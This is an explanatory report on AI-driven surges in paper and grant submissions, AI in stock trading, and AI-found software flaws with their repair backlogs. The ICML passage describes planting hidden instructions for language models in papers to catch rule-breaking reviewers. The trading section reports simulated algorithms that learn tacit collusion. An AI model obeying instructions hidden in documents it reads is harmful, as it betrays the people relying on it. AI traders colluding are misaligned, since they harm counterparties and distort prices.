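The largest increases are in computer science, where researchers publish mainly through conferences that review full papers. The figures below come from *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) and from two pages by the organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science: *Explaining the New Policies* and the public list of submissions.

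| Conference | Earlier submissions | Latest submissions | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR (machine learning) | 20,000 for 2026 | 60,000 for 2027 | 200% |
| ICML (machine learning) | 6,538 for 2023 | 24,661 for 2026 | 277% |
| CHI (human–computer interaction) | 3,182 for 2023 | 6,730 for 2026 | 112% |
| STOC (theoretical computer science) | about 800 for 2026 | 1,665 for 2027 | 108% |

Machine learning would have grown without AI tools because the field has attracted many people and a lot of money, but ICLR's submissions rose by 67% between its 2025 and 2026 editions and then tripled. Theoretical computer science is a better test of the tools' effect because it had no such boom. SODA, one of its conferences, received 50% more submissions for 2027 than for 2026, ITCS received 66% more, and STOC received about twice as many.

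When submissions increase, a conference can accept more papers, so the standard does not automatically rise. ICML accepted 6,552 papers in 2026, slightly more than the 6,538 it received in 2023. If a conference accepts the same share each year, a paper of a given quality may keep the same chance of acceptance however many others are submitted. An ICML paper then becomes less of a distinction, because thousands of other authors also have one.

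Funders cannot do this unless their budgets grow. Applications for European Research Council Starting Grants rose by 60.4% in a year, and those for its Advanced Grants rose by 37% between 2024 and 2026, according to *Optimal Large-Contest Design*. If the budget and the size of each grant stay the same, a 60.4% rise in applications cuts the success rate by 38%, for example from 12% to 7.5%.

### Caps and lotteries

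In September 2025 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, began to limit each lead researcher to six applications a year. The agency said one applicant had submitted more than 40 in a single round, most of them apparently written at least partly by AI. It also refuses applications that AI has substantially developed, though it has the same trouble detecting AI use as Kusumegi and colleagues.

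A cap stops one person from swamping the reviewers, but it does little about growth in the number of applicants or about researchers who now send two applications a year instead of one. The NIH itself said that few people submit more than six. Applicants under a cap can also put more into each application, so standards can keep rising even after the number of applications stops growing.

The British Academy awards one class of grants by lottery among proposals that meet a quality threshold, and the Swiss National Science Foundation may use a lottery for proposals that tie at its funding line. *Optimal Large-Contest Design* gives a theoretical reason for the British Academy's method. If a funder wants the most total effort and can measure quality almost perfectly, it should set a threshold and choose at random above it, because this attracts people who would otherwise not compete. If its measurements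 are noisy, it should reward the best performers instead, because otherwise strong applicants have too little reason to try hard.

A lottery also removes the reward for polishing a proposal that is already above the threshold. But each extra proposal that passes gives the applicant another chance of funding, and AI makes proposals easier to write. A funder that uses a lottery therefore needs to cap applications as well.

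### STOC's new rules

STOC's organisers tried several limits at once for the 2027 conference. To explain them, the committee wrote that AI had made it much easier to produce papers that solve important open problems without the authors understanding the problem. It was concerned that there would be too many submissions for its 99 members to discuss properly, that newcomers who did not know the field's standards would send mediocre papers, and that authors who could not answer basic questions would give useless talks.

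STOC's call for papers now limits each author to five submissions. Authors must give their names and post the paper on arXiv before the deadline. They may use AI but must disclose any substantial use. The committee promises to read only the first twelve pages, so authors gain little by adding more.

Each paper also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains it. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require the author to be visible and ban AI-generated presenters, but allow authors to use AI to help with the slides. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

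The committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions with the limits and many more without them. It received 1,665 with the limits, or about 17 per committee member. The previous committee received about eight per member, if it was the same size. Nobody can say how many submissions the limits prevented, because no parallel conference kept the old rules. The five-paper cap probably stopped only a few people, since most researchers never had five papers ready at once.

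The video may be more effective because it takes a person's time. Suppose an AI needs an hour to write a paper, and a person needs a day to understand it and record the talk. An author with five papers would still need five days, however fast the AI gets. For weak submissions, the rule adds the most work for authors who would not otherwise have read their own papers. Still, an author can read out a script that AI wrote, and reviewers can't ask questions during a recording.

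Publishing the names puts reputations at stake, but it can also hurt unknown researchers, including many of the non-native speakers whom language models had helped. Kusumegi and colleagues warned that once polished writing stops being informative, reviewers may rely more on authors' status and institutions. Reviewers can do this more easily when they see the names.

### Has the standard itself risen?

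The clearest statement of rising standards comes from TMLR, a machine learning journal. According to its *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026), from January 2027 its editors will expect projects to be "much more ambitious than one or two years ago", because AI allows much more ambitious work for the same human effort. TMLR has asked reviewers whether a paper's claims are sound and would interest some readers, not whether the paper beats other submissions. Its standard is therefore rising even without a contest in the usual sense.

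The same editors write that science still judges individual papers by thresholds similar to those of years ago. So the rise in standards they describe is a decision about next year, and nobody yet knows how strictly reviewers will apply it.

The standard for impressing experts has already changed. In November 2026 Yupan Liu published an AI-assisted proof that QIP(2) = PSPACE, which settles how much a quantum computer can verify in a two-message exchange with a powerful but untrusted machine. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in a 25 November blog post that it would have been a top result of 2025, but he had almost forgotten it days after it appeared. This is one person's impression, and it concerns attention more than acceptance. STOC's decisions, due in February 2027, will be a better test. If it accepts 200 papers, the acceptance rate will be 25% with 800 submissions but 12% with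 1,665.

Hiring committees face the same problem with publication lists. In *How Will We Judge?*, a blog post of November 2026, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported a proposal by a group of theory faculty that committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, along with any earlier ones, and test how well the candidate understands them. If committees agree, a fourth recent paper would not help a candidate, who could spend the time improving the other three. The cutoff date implies that older papers are still evidence about the person who wrote them. It also favours people with long records from before July 2026 over those who are just starting.

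### Reviewers who use AI

Reviewers have the same tools as authors. In an early study cited by Kim and colleagues, Liang and colleagues estimated that language models had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the review text at several computing conferences. By 2026 the share was much higher.

At ICML 2026, Kim and colleagues randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to one of two policies. The conservative policy banned any use of language models in reviewing. The permissive policy let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to assess the paper or write the review.

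| | Ban | Limited use allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that a detector classed as human-written | 52.2% | 37.0% |
| Reviewers who admitted to using a language model | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Average score given to papers | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Papers accepted | about 27% | about 27% |

The permissive policy made reviews 5.5% to 7.7% longer, and the area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, rated them very slightly better. It made no real difference to scores or decisions. This suggests that help with reading and wording doesn't bias reviewers for or against a paper, but it is little evidence of what would happen if AI judged the papers. More than a third of the reviewers under the permissive policy admitted to at least one banned use, so some AI judgement was probably present in that group too.

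The first two rows of the table give different estimates of how many people broke the ban. The detector classed nearly half of the reviews under the ban as something other than human-written, while fewer than a quarter of the reviewers admitted using AI. Some people will have hidden their use even though the survey was anonymous, and its 1,486 respondents were a small fraction of those involved. The detector probably made errors too. Kim and colleagues cite a test on 50,156 reviews in which five detectors often classed human reviews with AI-polished wording as AI-written. ICML's organisers used a more reliable method, planting hidden instructions for language models in the papers. This exposed several hundred reviewers who had broken the rules by giving papers to a model, and the organisers rejected those reviewers' own submissions.

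That punishment was possible because many ICML reviewers also submit papers to the conference. ICML requires qualified authors to review other people's papers, so the number of reviewers grows with the number of submissions. If each of the 24,661 papers needed three reviews, the 17,886 reviewers would write about four each. But reviewing does not help their own papers get accepted, so they have a reason to do it as quickly as possible, and AI makes a quick review look thorough.

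Other conferences and journals have made AI part of their review process. The machine learning conference AISTATS will send authors an AI review along with the human ones, according to its *Call for Papers*. Since July 2026, TMLR has given every submission one AI review that assesses only whether the work is sound. Human reviewers are an imperfect benchmark for judging soundness. In an experiment at a large machine learning conference, cited by Kim and colleagues, researchers inserted a flaw into a paper, and only one of 79 human reviews spotted it.

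### The race among research assistants

Many economics graduates now spend a year or two as research assistants before applying for a doctorate. Labs pay them modestly and offer a strong recommendation letter if they do well. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon*, by Shaohui Wang, models what happens to this exchange when everyone gets AI and the number of doctoral places stays the same.

In Wang's model, an assistant works hard if the place is worth enough and the effort is cheap enough:

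increase in the chance of a place × value of the place ≥ cost of working hard

In an invented example, a place is worth 100 and a good letter raises the chance of getting one by 30 percentage points, so the letter is worth 30. On the same scale, the burden of hard work is 20 for an able assistant and 40 for a less able one, so only the able one works hard and a good letter identifies able people. AI then cuts the burdens to 12 and 18, and both work hard. More good letters now compete for the same places, so each raises the chance by only, say, 20 points. The able assistant's net gain falls from 10 to 8, even though the work is much easier.

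Wang describes a related problem, "effort laundering", in which an assistant can hand in polished code or a literature review with hardly any thought behind it. Professors who care about their reputation as referees will instead base their letters on the assistant's new ideas. This could favour students from elite universities, who get more practice at producing them.

Demand for assistants depends on what the professor wants. A professor who wants as many papers as possible uses AI for the routine tasks and hires people, if any, mainly to manage it. One who wants a single important paper might hire one very good assistant to help with the ideas. The model assumes that only people working with AI can do the creative part. That assumption looks doubtful now that STOC's committee has described authors submitting solutions they do not understand to open problems.

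Wang's prediction about pay also contradicts the paper's own formula. Wang writes that the assistants' wage must fall or stay the same as letters lose value, unless the work gets easier. Under the formula, a less valuable letter has to come with a higher wage or easier work, or some assistants would leave. Pay could still fall, but only if AI makes the work easier by enough to make up for the weaker letter. Wang did not test the model on data but suggests checking whether successful applicants need more papers while the share who get places stays the same.

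A Chinese campaign shows how hard it is to stop competing on paper counts. Han Xiaoguang of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, is behind an appeal for "slow research", which asks professors not to choose graduate students by their number of papers. Hou (侯) reported in *一份“慢科研”倡议和一群慢不下来的本科生* (2026) ("A 'slow research' appeal and the undergraduates who can't slow down") that online opinion had turned sharply within a month. A student who slows down benefits only if the professors choosing applicants have actually stopped counting papers.

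### What people do now, and whether AI can do the checking

The work of explaining papers has grown most clearly, because organisers now require it. At 25 minutes each, the videos for STOC's 1,665 papers would last almost 700 hours, not counting preparation. TMLR reports that an editor invited researchers to discuss ten submissions headed for rejection, and most could not answer questions about their own work. The editor had picked papers that already looked bad, so this does not show how common the problem is, but it explains why the journal now plans interviews.

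Checking has grown too, and AI both does some of this work and creates some of it for authors. Google's Paper Assistant Tool gives authors private comments on a draft, and ICLR (2026) offered it free to everyone submitting, partly to raise the standard of submissions. At ICML, 31% of survey respondents with experimental results said its comments had led them to run new experiments. Among those with theoretical results, 35.4% said it had found significant gaps that took over an hour to fix. Even if the tool helps all authors equally, readers get more reliable papers. STOC had tried a similar check of mathematical rigour for its 2026 conference, and only the authors and the trial's organisers could see the results.

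The evidence on choosing problems is thinner. TMLR will ask authors how each paper fits their wider research plans, which rewards people who choose well. Yet *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus* (2024) found that research using AI covers a narrower range of topics and leads to less follow-on work, though most of its evidence predates language models. Kusumegi and colleagues found that adopters of language models cite newer work and more books. Both findings can be true if individual researchers read more widely while the field concentrates on the same popular problems.

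Drafting and polishing English now take less human work, as do some of the routine coding and literature searches that assistants used to do. These records don't measure hours or jobs, so it isn't clear whether the new work of explaining and checking offsets the work AI has taken over.

Machine-verified proofs can reduce the reviewing needed in mathematics, but they don't eliminate it. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. The author, or an AI, writes the proof in the checker's language, and once it passes, nobody has to search the steps for mistakes. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper, because a correct proof of the wrong statement also passes. This is usually much quicker than reading the whole proof.

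But STOC's committee did not list wrong proofs among its three concerns. Even if machines checked every proof, its members would still have to decide which of 1,665 correct papers matter most, and its audience would still have time for only some of the talks. Suppose a reviewer spends five hours checking a paper and three deciding how important it is. Perfect machine checking would cut the eight hours to three, so the same reviewers could handle about 2.7 times as many papers, which is less than the tripling in submissions that ICLR saw in a single year.

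Outside mathematics, the saving is smaller. Software can rerun an analysis and detect numbers that do not add up, but it cannot determine from the paper whether anyone did the experiment. Questioning the authors helps, but it also takes reviewers' time, so TMLR plans to use an automated system for its author interviews.

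## Market data on AI in investing

A correct forecast of a share price stops making money once enough people trade on it. Suppose an analyst works out that a share selling for £10 is worth £11. Buying it pushes the price up a little, and other investors who reach the same answer push it up further. At £11, the forecast is still correct, but nobody can profit from it. To profit, an investor has to know something that the price does not yet reflect, so the standard rises whenever rivals learn more.

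The economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in 1980 that market prices can't reflect all available information. If they did, nobody would pay for research, and without research prices would stop being accurate. Some profit has to remain to cover the cost of research. If AI makes research cheaper, their reasoning implies that prices will become more accurate and that anyone who does the same research as everyone else will earn smaller profits.

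### Predictors that academics gave away

When academics publish a way to predict share returns, every investor gets it at once. McLean and Pontiff, in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), measured what happened to 97 such predictors, including a company's size and its recent returns. For each one, they simulated buying the fifth of shares it ranked highest and selling short the fifth it ranked lowest, which is a bet that their prices will fall. The average return was 0.58% a month in the period the original researchers studied. It fell to 0.40% in the almost five years between the end of that period and publication, and to 0.26% after publication.

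Researchers who test enough variables will find some that predicted returns only by chance, and those should fail as soon as the original data end. After allowing for differences between predictors, McLean and Pontiff found that returns were 26% lower between the end of the original data and publication, and 58% lower after publication. Luck can therefore explain at most 26 percentage points of the fall, and investors who learned from the papers probably caused at least the other 32.

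Trading records are consistent with this. After publication, investors traded the shares in these portfolios more and shifted their short selling towards those the predictor ranked lowest. The predictors kept more of their value among shares that are risky or hard to trade, where copying the strategy costs more. Competition had not removed all of the profit by 2013, when the data end.

### Trading on headlines with GPT-4

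Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, asked GPT-4 whether news headlines were good, bad or neutral for the companies they mentioned. The headlines covered 4,123 American companies from October 2021 to May 2024. Each morning a simulated portfolio bought the shares with good overnight news, sold short those with bad news, and closed its positions by the end of the day. It earned 0.34% a day on average before trading costs.

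GPT-4's labels matched the direction of the overnight price jump on 93% of days, but nobody could have used them to profit from the jump, which was over when the market opened. The profit came from prices that kept moving afterwards. Prices hardly moved after the open following earnings reports and clinical trial results, so even a correct label was worth nothing. They moved more after news that takes more interpretation, such as executives trading their own company's shares, and the movement was largest for small companies and bad news. GPT-3.5 earned less than GPT-4, and the oldest models lost money.

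Such tests can fail because the model already knows what happened. If researchers ask about an early March 2023 headline on Silicon Valley Bank, a model trained on data from later that year may remember that the bank collapsed. The simulated profits would look excellent, but no trader could have earned them. Lopez-Lira and Tang avoided this by using only headlines from after September 2021, when their model's training data ended. *A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) lists leaked data among the problems that researchers often understate. It also lists the extra return that investors get for holding shares that are hard to sell, which can look like skill.

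Newer models are harder to test fairly, because a fair test uses only prices from after a model's training data end. For a model with training data up to mid-2026, there are only a few months of such prices, so the long, clean records are all for models that are now out of date.

### Hedge funds after ChatGPT

Hedge funds, which are lightly regulated investment funds for wealthy clients and institutions, rarely disclose their methods. Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Asset Management*, therefore used the trades of 644 hedge fund companies to infer which ones used generative AI. They had ChatGPT read transcripts of earnings calls, in which a company's managers discuss results with investors, and answer 14 questions about the company, such as whether it expected its revenue to rise. They then tested whether these answers helped explain which shares a fund bought and sold,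 beyond facts such as the company's size and analysts' recommendations. Adding any 14 numbers would explain the trades slightly better by chance, so they counted a fund as an adopter only if the improvement was too large to be likely by chance.

Their estimates of adoption can be compared with the results of Lopez-Lira and Tang's headline strategy. The Sharpe ratio in the table is a strategy's average return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much the return varies.

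| Period | Sharpe ratio of the headline strategy | Hedge funds using generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2021 | 6.54 | almost none |
| 2022 | 3.68 | 21% |
| 2023 | 2.33 | over 40% |
| 2024 (January to May for the strategy) | 1.22 | nearly 60% |

The strategy lost four-fifths of its Sharpe ratio as adoption spread, but AI can't easily explain the whole fall. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, so the drop between 2021 and 2022 came before most investors had access to either. The first Sharpe ratio also covers only one quarter. Lopez-Lira and Tang call the link suggestive and say changing market conditions may have contributed. Even in the good years, only traders with very low costs, such as market makers, could have kept the profit. In i3-invest's *Basic ChatGPT Strategy Vulnerable to Arbitrage*, Lopez-Lira says the basic version has probably stopped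 working, though it might do better in less efficient markets.

Sheng and colleagues found that hedge funds at the 75th percentile of reliance on AI earned two to four percentage points more a year, after adjusting for risk, than those at the 25th. Other asset managers adopted the same tools and gained little or nothing. Among hedge funds, the large, old and active ones benefited, and the gain was about five times as large at companies that had advertised AI jobs before ChatGPT came out.

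The main weakness is that the researchers inferred ChatGPT use and never observed it directly. Goyal (2025), who discussed the paper at a conference, called measuring ChatGPT use the biggest challenge and the researchers' solution clever. A fund with its own good method for reading earnings calls could be mistaken for an adopter. But only about 3% of funds met the test for adoption before 2022, and when Sheng and colleagues surveyed 45 hedge funds in 2025, they found a similar rise in use. The returns are calculated from the share holdings that funds report each quarter, so they leave out short positions and fees.

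A longer record suggests that this kind of lead fades. Chen, Sialm and Xu (2026), in *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, studied funds that name AI techniques in their strategy descriptions, most of which predate ChatGPT. According to NBER's summary, *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026), these funds beat other hedge funds by about 0.5 percentage points a month before 2017. After that, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero, and early adopters of AI lost their lead too.

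The AI funds probably didn't lose their lead by copying each other. They held little more than 1% of hedge fund assets, and their returns were less correlated with one another, at 0.02 on average against 0.12 for other funds. The correlation finding is not settled, because an August 2025 version of the paper reported that AI funds moved together more than other funds. The AI funds may instead have lost their lead because rivals used similar methods without advertising them. Meng and Chen (2026) simulate the more worrying case, in which many AI investors draw on the same data, make similar predictions and destroy the returns they are looking for.

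### Analysts and portfolio managers

AI was already a strong competitor to human fund managers before ChatGPT. Marginal Revolution's *Do AI-powered mutual funds outperform the market?* (2021) quotes a study by Rui Chen and Jinjuan Ren in which AI-run funds did not beat the market but did beat similar funds run by humans. The AI-run funds had lower trading costs, picked better shares and showed fewer human biases.

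Human judgement could still improve a machine's forecasts. A 2024 study by Cao, Jiang, Wang and Yang, cited by Sheng and colleagues, found that people and AI complement each other in analysing shares. The AI did better where there was a lot of clear information, while people did better where the accounts reveal less, for example at companies in financial distress.

Sheng and colleagues' own data are less favourable to human judgement. Funds' trades earned an average of 2.57% over the next quarter when they matched the direction ChatGPT's answers implied, and 0.35% when they went against it. Some of the opposing trades may have had other purposes, such as reducing risk, but the managers who made them do not seem to have known much that the AI missed. Together with the larger gains at companies with AI staff, this suggests that people added more by setting up the system than by overruling it.

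All of these measurements end in 2024 or earlier. Since then, professional forecasters' lead over AI in the Metaculus tournaments has almost disappeared. If the same has happened to company analysts, their earnings forecasts now add little to a machine's, but that is an inference from questions about elections and car deliveries. Analysts can also get information that isn't in any public document by talking to a company's managers, customers and suppliers.

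Setting up an AI system takes few people. In SMU's *Are AI and Big Data Creating Competitive Advantages* (2025), a researcher named Hu puts the share of AI specialists in asset management at just under 2%, up from less than 1% in the early 2000s, and says a fund needs only a few. Hedgeweek reports that stock pickers in China are investing heavily in AI to keep up with computer-driven funds, whose excess returns have narrowed sharply. Both sides are spending more, mostly on machines and a few specialists.

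### Did prices become more accurate?

Share prices usually take weeks to fully absorb an earnings announcement. Sheng and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's arrival, the shares that AI-reliant hedge funds owned most heavily reacted more strongly in the first two days after an announcement and drifted less over the following 60. This is consistent with AI helping prices reach the right level sooner.

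When only some hedge funds used AI, trading became more expensive for other investors, because market makers widen their spreads to cover losses to better-informed traders, as they do in the speed races. In 2022, when about a fifth of hedge funds used AI, spreads were wider on the shares those funds traded most, and the effect was seven times as large on earnings days. By 2024, adoption had risen to about 60%, which eliminated the extra spread on earnings days.

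Prices became somewhat more accurate, but much of the profit was probably a transfer between investors. Investors together own the whole market, so before costs, one investor's extra return comes from others. The information in headlines and earnings calls was also already public, and Lopez-Lira and Tang found that prices absorbed it within about two days without help from their strategy. Trading on it a day sooner is worth a lot to the trader but much less to the rest of the economy, unless a company is raising money that day. Long-run records of what customers pay for finance also give little reason to expect that savings on research will reach them.

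### Companies that write for machines

Companies have adapted their reports to the software that reads them. Automated downloads of American companies' annual and quarterly filings rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016, according to NBER's *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Cao, Jiang and colleagues found in *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening* that companies with more machine readers made their filings easier for software to process and avoided words that software counts as negative.

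"How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening" uses two events to show that machine readers caused companies to change the wording of their filings. In 2011 Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list of words that are negative in a financial context, which investors could program software to count. In 2018 Google released BERT, a language model that interprets words in context. After each event, companies whose filings had many machine readers made them sound less negative by the new measure. The effect was larger at companies that needed to raise money and at those with less risk of being sued over what they wrote.

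Software that rates company statements by counting positive and negative words scores "we closed the plant after losses" lower than "we moved production to a more efficient site", even if both describe the same event. A company that switches to the second wording gains only until investors notice and buy software that reads better. GPT-4's advantage over other models was largest for press releases, which companies write themselves. Lopez-Lira and Tang think this may be because it handles carefully managed messages better. A company can test its drafts on the same model before publishing, so each improvement in the software gives it a reason to rewrite. Cao and colleagues say that this process may spread information better but could also lead to manipulation.

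### Algorithms that learn to hold back

AI traders may also learn not to compete, which can be more profitable. In an invented example, two traders both know that a share selling for £100 is worth £110, and every 1,000 shares either buys raises the price they both pay by £1. If they compete, each buys about 3,330 shares, the price rises to about £106.70 and each makes about £11,100. If both hold back and buy 2,500 each, the price rises only to £105 and each makes £12,500. But if one buys only 2,500, the other can make about £14,100 by buying 3,750, so restraint normally breaks down.

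Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which the informed traders were algorithms that learn by trial and error. The algorithms learned to trade less aggressively without any agreement or communication, and they did so in two ways. Some learned to treat an unexpected price move as a sign that a rival had traded too much, and responded by trading aggressively for a while, which made trading too much unprofitable. In noisier markets, algorithms that lost money on aggressive trades through bad luck stopped trying them, and because they all learned in the same way, they all became cautious. In both cases, the algorithms earned more than they would have by competing, and prices were less accurate.

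Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion", which normally means a secret agreement, when the researchers themselves say there was none. Economists do call this outcome "tacit collusion", and the people on the other side of the trades lose the same amount whatever it is called. The Wharton paper's setting is a more serious limitation. Yang (2025) explains that it examines how simple algorithms behave once they have finished learning, in a trading game that repeats forever. Real markets change, and new rivals arrive with different methods. The speed races on the London exchange are evidence that trading firms can still compete very hard.

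### Rules for markets that people can't read

*Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026), a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's Jackson Hole conference, cites an experiment by Anand and colleagues in which trial-and-error algorithms coordinated more than language models did. Regulators could therefore require a mix of AI types in a market. Brunnermeier also suggests that since algorithms leave no messages or motives to investigate, the law could base liability on the outcome and require firms to show that they had not colluded. Batch auctions, random closing times and less detailed public data would make it harder for algorithms to spot and punish a rival that stops coordinating.

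These proposals prepare for a broader risk that Brunnermeier calls asymmetric understanding. AI has learned from a large record of human behaviour and can often predict how people will respond, while people may be unable to explain what an AI trader is doing. Prices would become harder to learn from because nobody could tell which information had moved them. This is compatible with Sheng and colleagues' results, since prices can reflect earnings news quickly even if nobody knows why they moved. But human traders are less willing to buy during a sudden fall they don't understand, so crashes could get worse. Brunnermeier describes this as a speculative, adverse scenario and thinks AI's benefits for finance will probably outweigh its risks.

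Central banks could be at a disadvantage because they have spent decades making themselves predictable. They explain how they will react to economic news, so markets adjust long-term interest rates before they act. AI traders can study every speech and set of minutes, but central banks can't study the traders the same way. The traders could take risky positions that would force central banks to cut rates or lend in a crisis. Brunnermeier recommends less transparency and simple, strict rules that have fewer details to exploit. Deliberately vague statements would no longer help because AI would find the pattern behind them, so central banks would have to make some choices truly at random within announced limits. They should also test whether banks could keep working if a widely used AI model failed or its supplier withdrew it.

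Some of the rules would keep people at work. Regulators could require a person to give final approval to trades above a certain size. If approvals are too frequent, people will approve everything, and someone who can't understand a trade can be blamed for it without controlling it. Brunnermeier's main proposal is to divide markets, with one venue for AI and another for slower, simpler orders. The slower venue would let people keep trading if the AI venue failed, and would keep their skills in use until then. Trading there would probably cost more on ordinary days, so investors would need a reason to use it.

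## Vulnerability and repair records in cyber security

Computer security involves a race, much like share trading, where the profit often goes to whoever acts on news first. The race begins when someone finds a *vulnerability*, a flaw in software that an attacker could use to break in. The finder can report the flaw to the software's maintainers, who write and release a repair, called a patch. Everyone who runs the software then has to install it. Defenders win if they install the patch before an attacker uses the flaw, so the standard they must meet is mostly one of speed.

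AI has made some of these stages much cheaper than others.

| Stage | What AI now does cheaply | What still waits on people |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | Searches the code | Choosing what to search |
| Reporting it | Writes the report | Confirming that the flaw is real |
| Repairing it | Drafts the patch | Testing and approving the change |
| Installing the patch | Helps to sort patches by urgency | Checking that nothing else breaks, accepting downtime |
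| Attacking first | Analyses published flaws and patches | Choosing targets |

Finding flaws has changed fastest. Language models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym, an academic benchmark, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). In six months of scanning, the company's models flagged over 29,000 possible flaws, and people had time to check about 6,000 of them. Experts quoted in Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI* see the same imbalance at a later stage, where repair is the bottleneck.

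### What the counts measure

Most known flaws get a number on a public list called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by 13 November. Another count stood at 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. In late September, experts were still projecting 96,000 for the full year. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to people using AI to search code for flaws.

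Annual submissions to the US government's vulnerability database had already risen 263% between 2020 and 2025. Some of that growth comes from a change in who files records, because the CVE programme has allowed more organisations to issue CVE numbers, according to the public scoreboard Zero Day Clock.

A newly recorded flaw is usually an old one that someone has just found. Suppose a program contains 1,000 flaws, and researchers find 20 of them one year and 200 the next. The yearly count grows tenfold although the program hasn't changed, and the program becomes safer once users install the 200 repairs. The danger rises only if attackers learn about the flaws from the record, or find them with the same tools, before users have the repairs.

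VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws and that this share has been stable. But if the total doubles, a stable share means twice as many exploited flaws, roughly 1,400 at November's count instead of 670 at the 2025 total. The share can also mislead because it falls whenever more organisations file records of minor flaws. For that reason, Zero Day Clock never divides the number of exploited flaws by the number recorded.

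Direct counts of exploited flaws avoid this problem, and they have risen too. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*, reports that Google's threat researchers counted 141 flaws that came to light and were exploited between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Google's total is far below VulnCheck's because the companies define and observe exploitation differently. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports that Google found exploitation grew by almost 100%, about as much as recorded flaws did.

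So far, attackers have not exploited flaws found by AI more than other flaws. Poireault (2026) reports in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* that attackers had exploited about 1% of the AI-found flaws by July, and that a VulnCheck researcher concluded AI was helping research more than exploitation. This does not mean the flaws are trivial. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery* that Google found them more likely than others to let an attacker run programs remotely on the victim's machine.

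Microsoft's monthly total counts the repairs the company has finished. In October 2026 it fixed 1,413 flaws (Kovacs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day*), more than the 1,261 it fixed in all of 2020, its record year before 2026. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs, 2026) notes that Microsoft credits language models for the volume of discoveries. Attackers were already using only one of October's flaws. Microsoft had patched more than 4,000 flaws in 2026, but the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities had added only 26 Microsoft flaws that year, which suggests that few of those patched mattered to attackers in practice.

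These are good figures for the defenders, but they stop at the release of the patch and don't show how many customers have installed it.

### The repair backlog

Microsoft can repair its own software, but much of the internet also depends on open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse and which a few volunteers often maintain. Since April 2026, Anthropic has given selected organisations access to its Mythos model through Project Glasswing to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic itself also reports flaws to open-source projects and records them in a public ledger.

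The harshest reading of that ledger is VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the researcher Patrick Garrity. On 2 November, Anthropic listed 37,966 findings, of which 7,349 were public. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, breaks down Garrity's count of the public ones:

| Status on 2 November 2026 | Findings |
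|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers, with no repair recorded | 4,866 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |

In the eight weeks before that date, the ledger gained 11,813 findings and 15 repairs.

The ledger's count of 217 fixed flaws understates what the project achieved. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing: 38.000 Funde, wie viele zählen?* ("38,000 finds, how many count?") that Glasswing's partners, such as Microsoft and Cisco, patch their own products without an entry in the ledger. Anthropic also updates the ledger only occasionally and in bulk. Garrity's search found 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, about twice the ledger's count of fixed flaws.

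Anthropic had confirmed 629 repairs by 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). That is almost three times the figure from four weeks earlier, though maintainers had probably finished some of the 412 newly confirmed repairs before November. It is only about one in eight of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported to 680 projects. At 412 repairs every four weeks, maintainers would need about ten months to fix the rest, assuming no new reports.

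Garrity blames the duplicates on delay, since the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the flaw first. The duplicates are also somewhat encouraging, because if separate searchers keep finding the same flaws, today's tools may be able to find only a limited number, which defenders could eventually work through. But a better model would find more, and programmers add new flaws as they write new code.

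### Reports, bounties and AI-made repairs

Many companies and projects pay bug bounties to outsiders who report genuine flaws. These programs were designed when a report took skill to write. Curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, began paying bounties in 2019. In a July 2025 blog post, *Death by a thousand slops*, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that about a fifth of that year's reports were worthless AI-written text and only about one in twenty described a real vulnerability. Each report took three or four of the seven people on curl's security team between half an hour and three hours each. Curl ended its bounty in January 2026.

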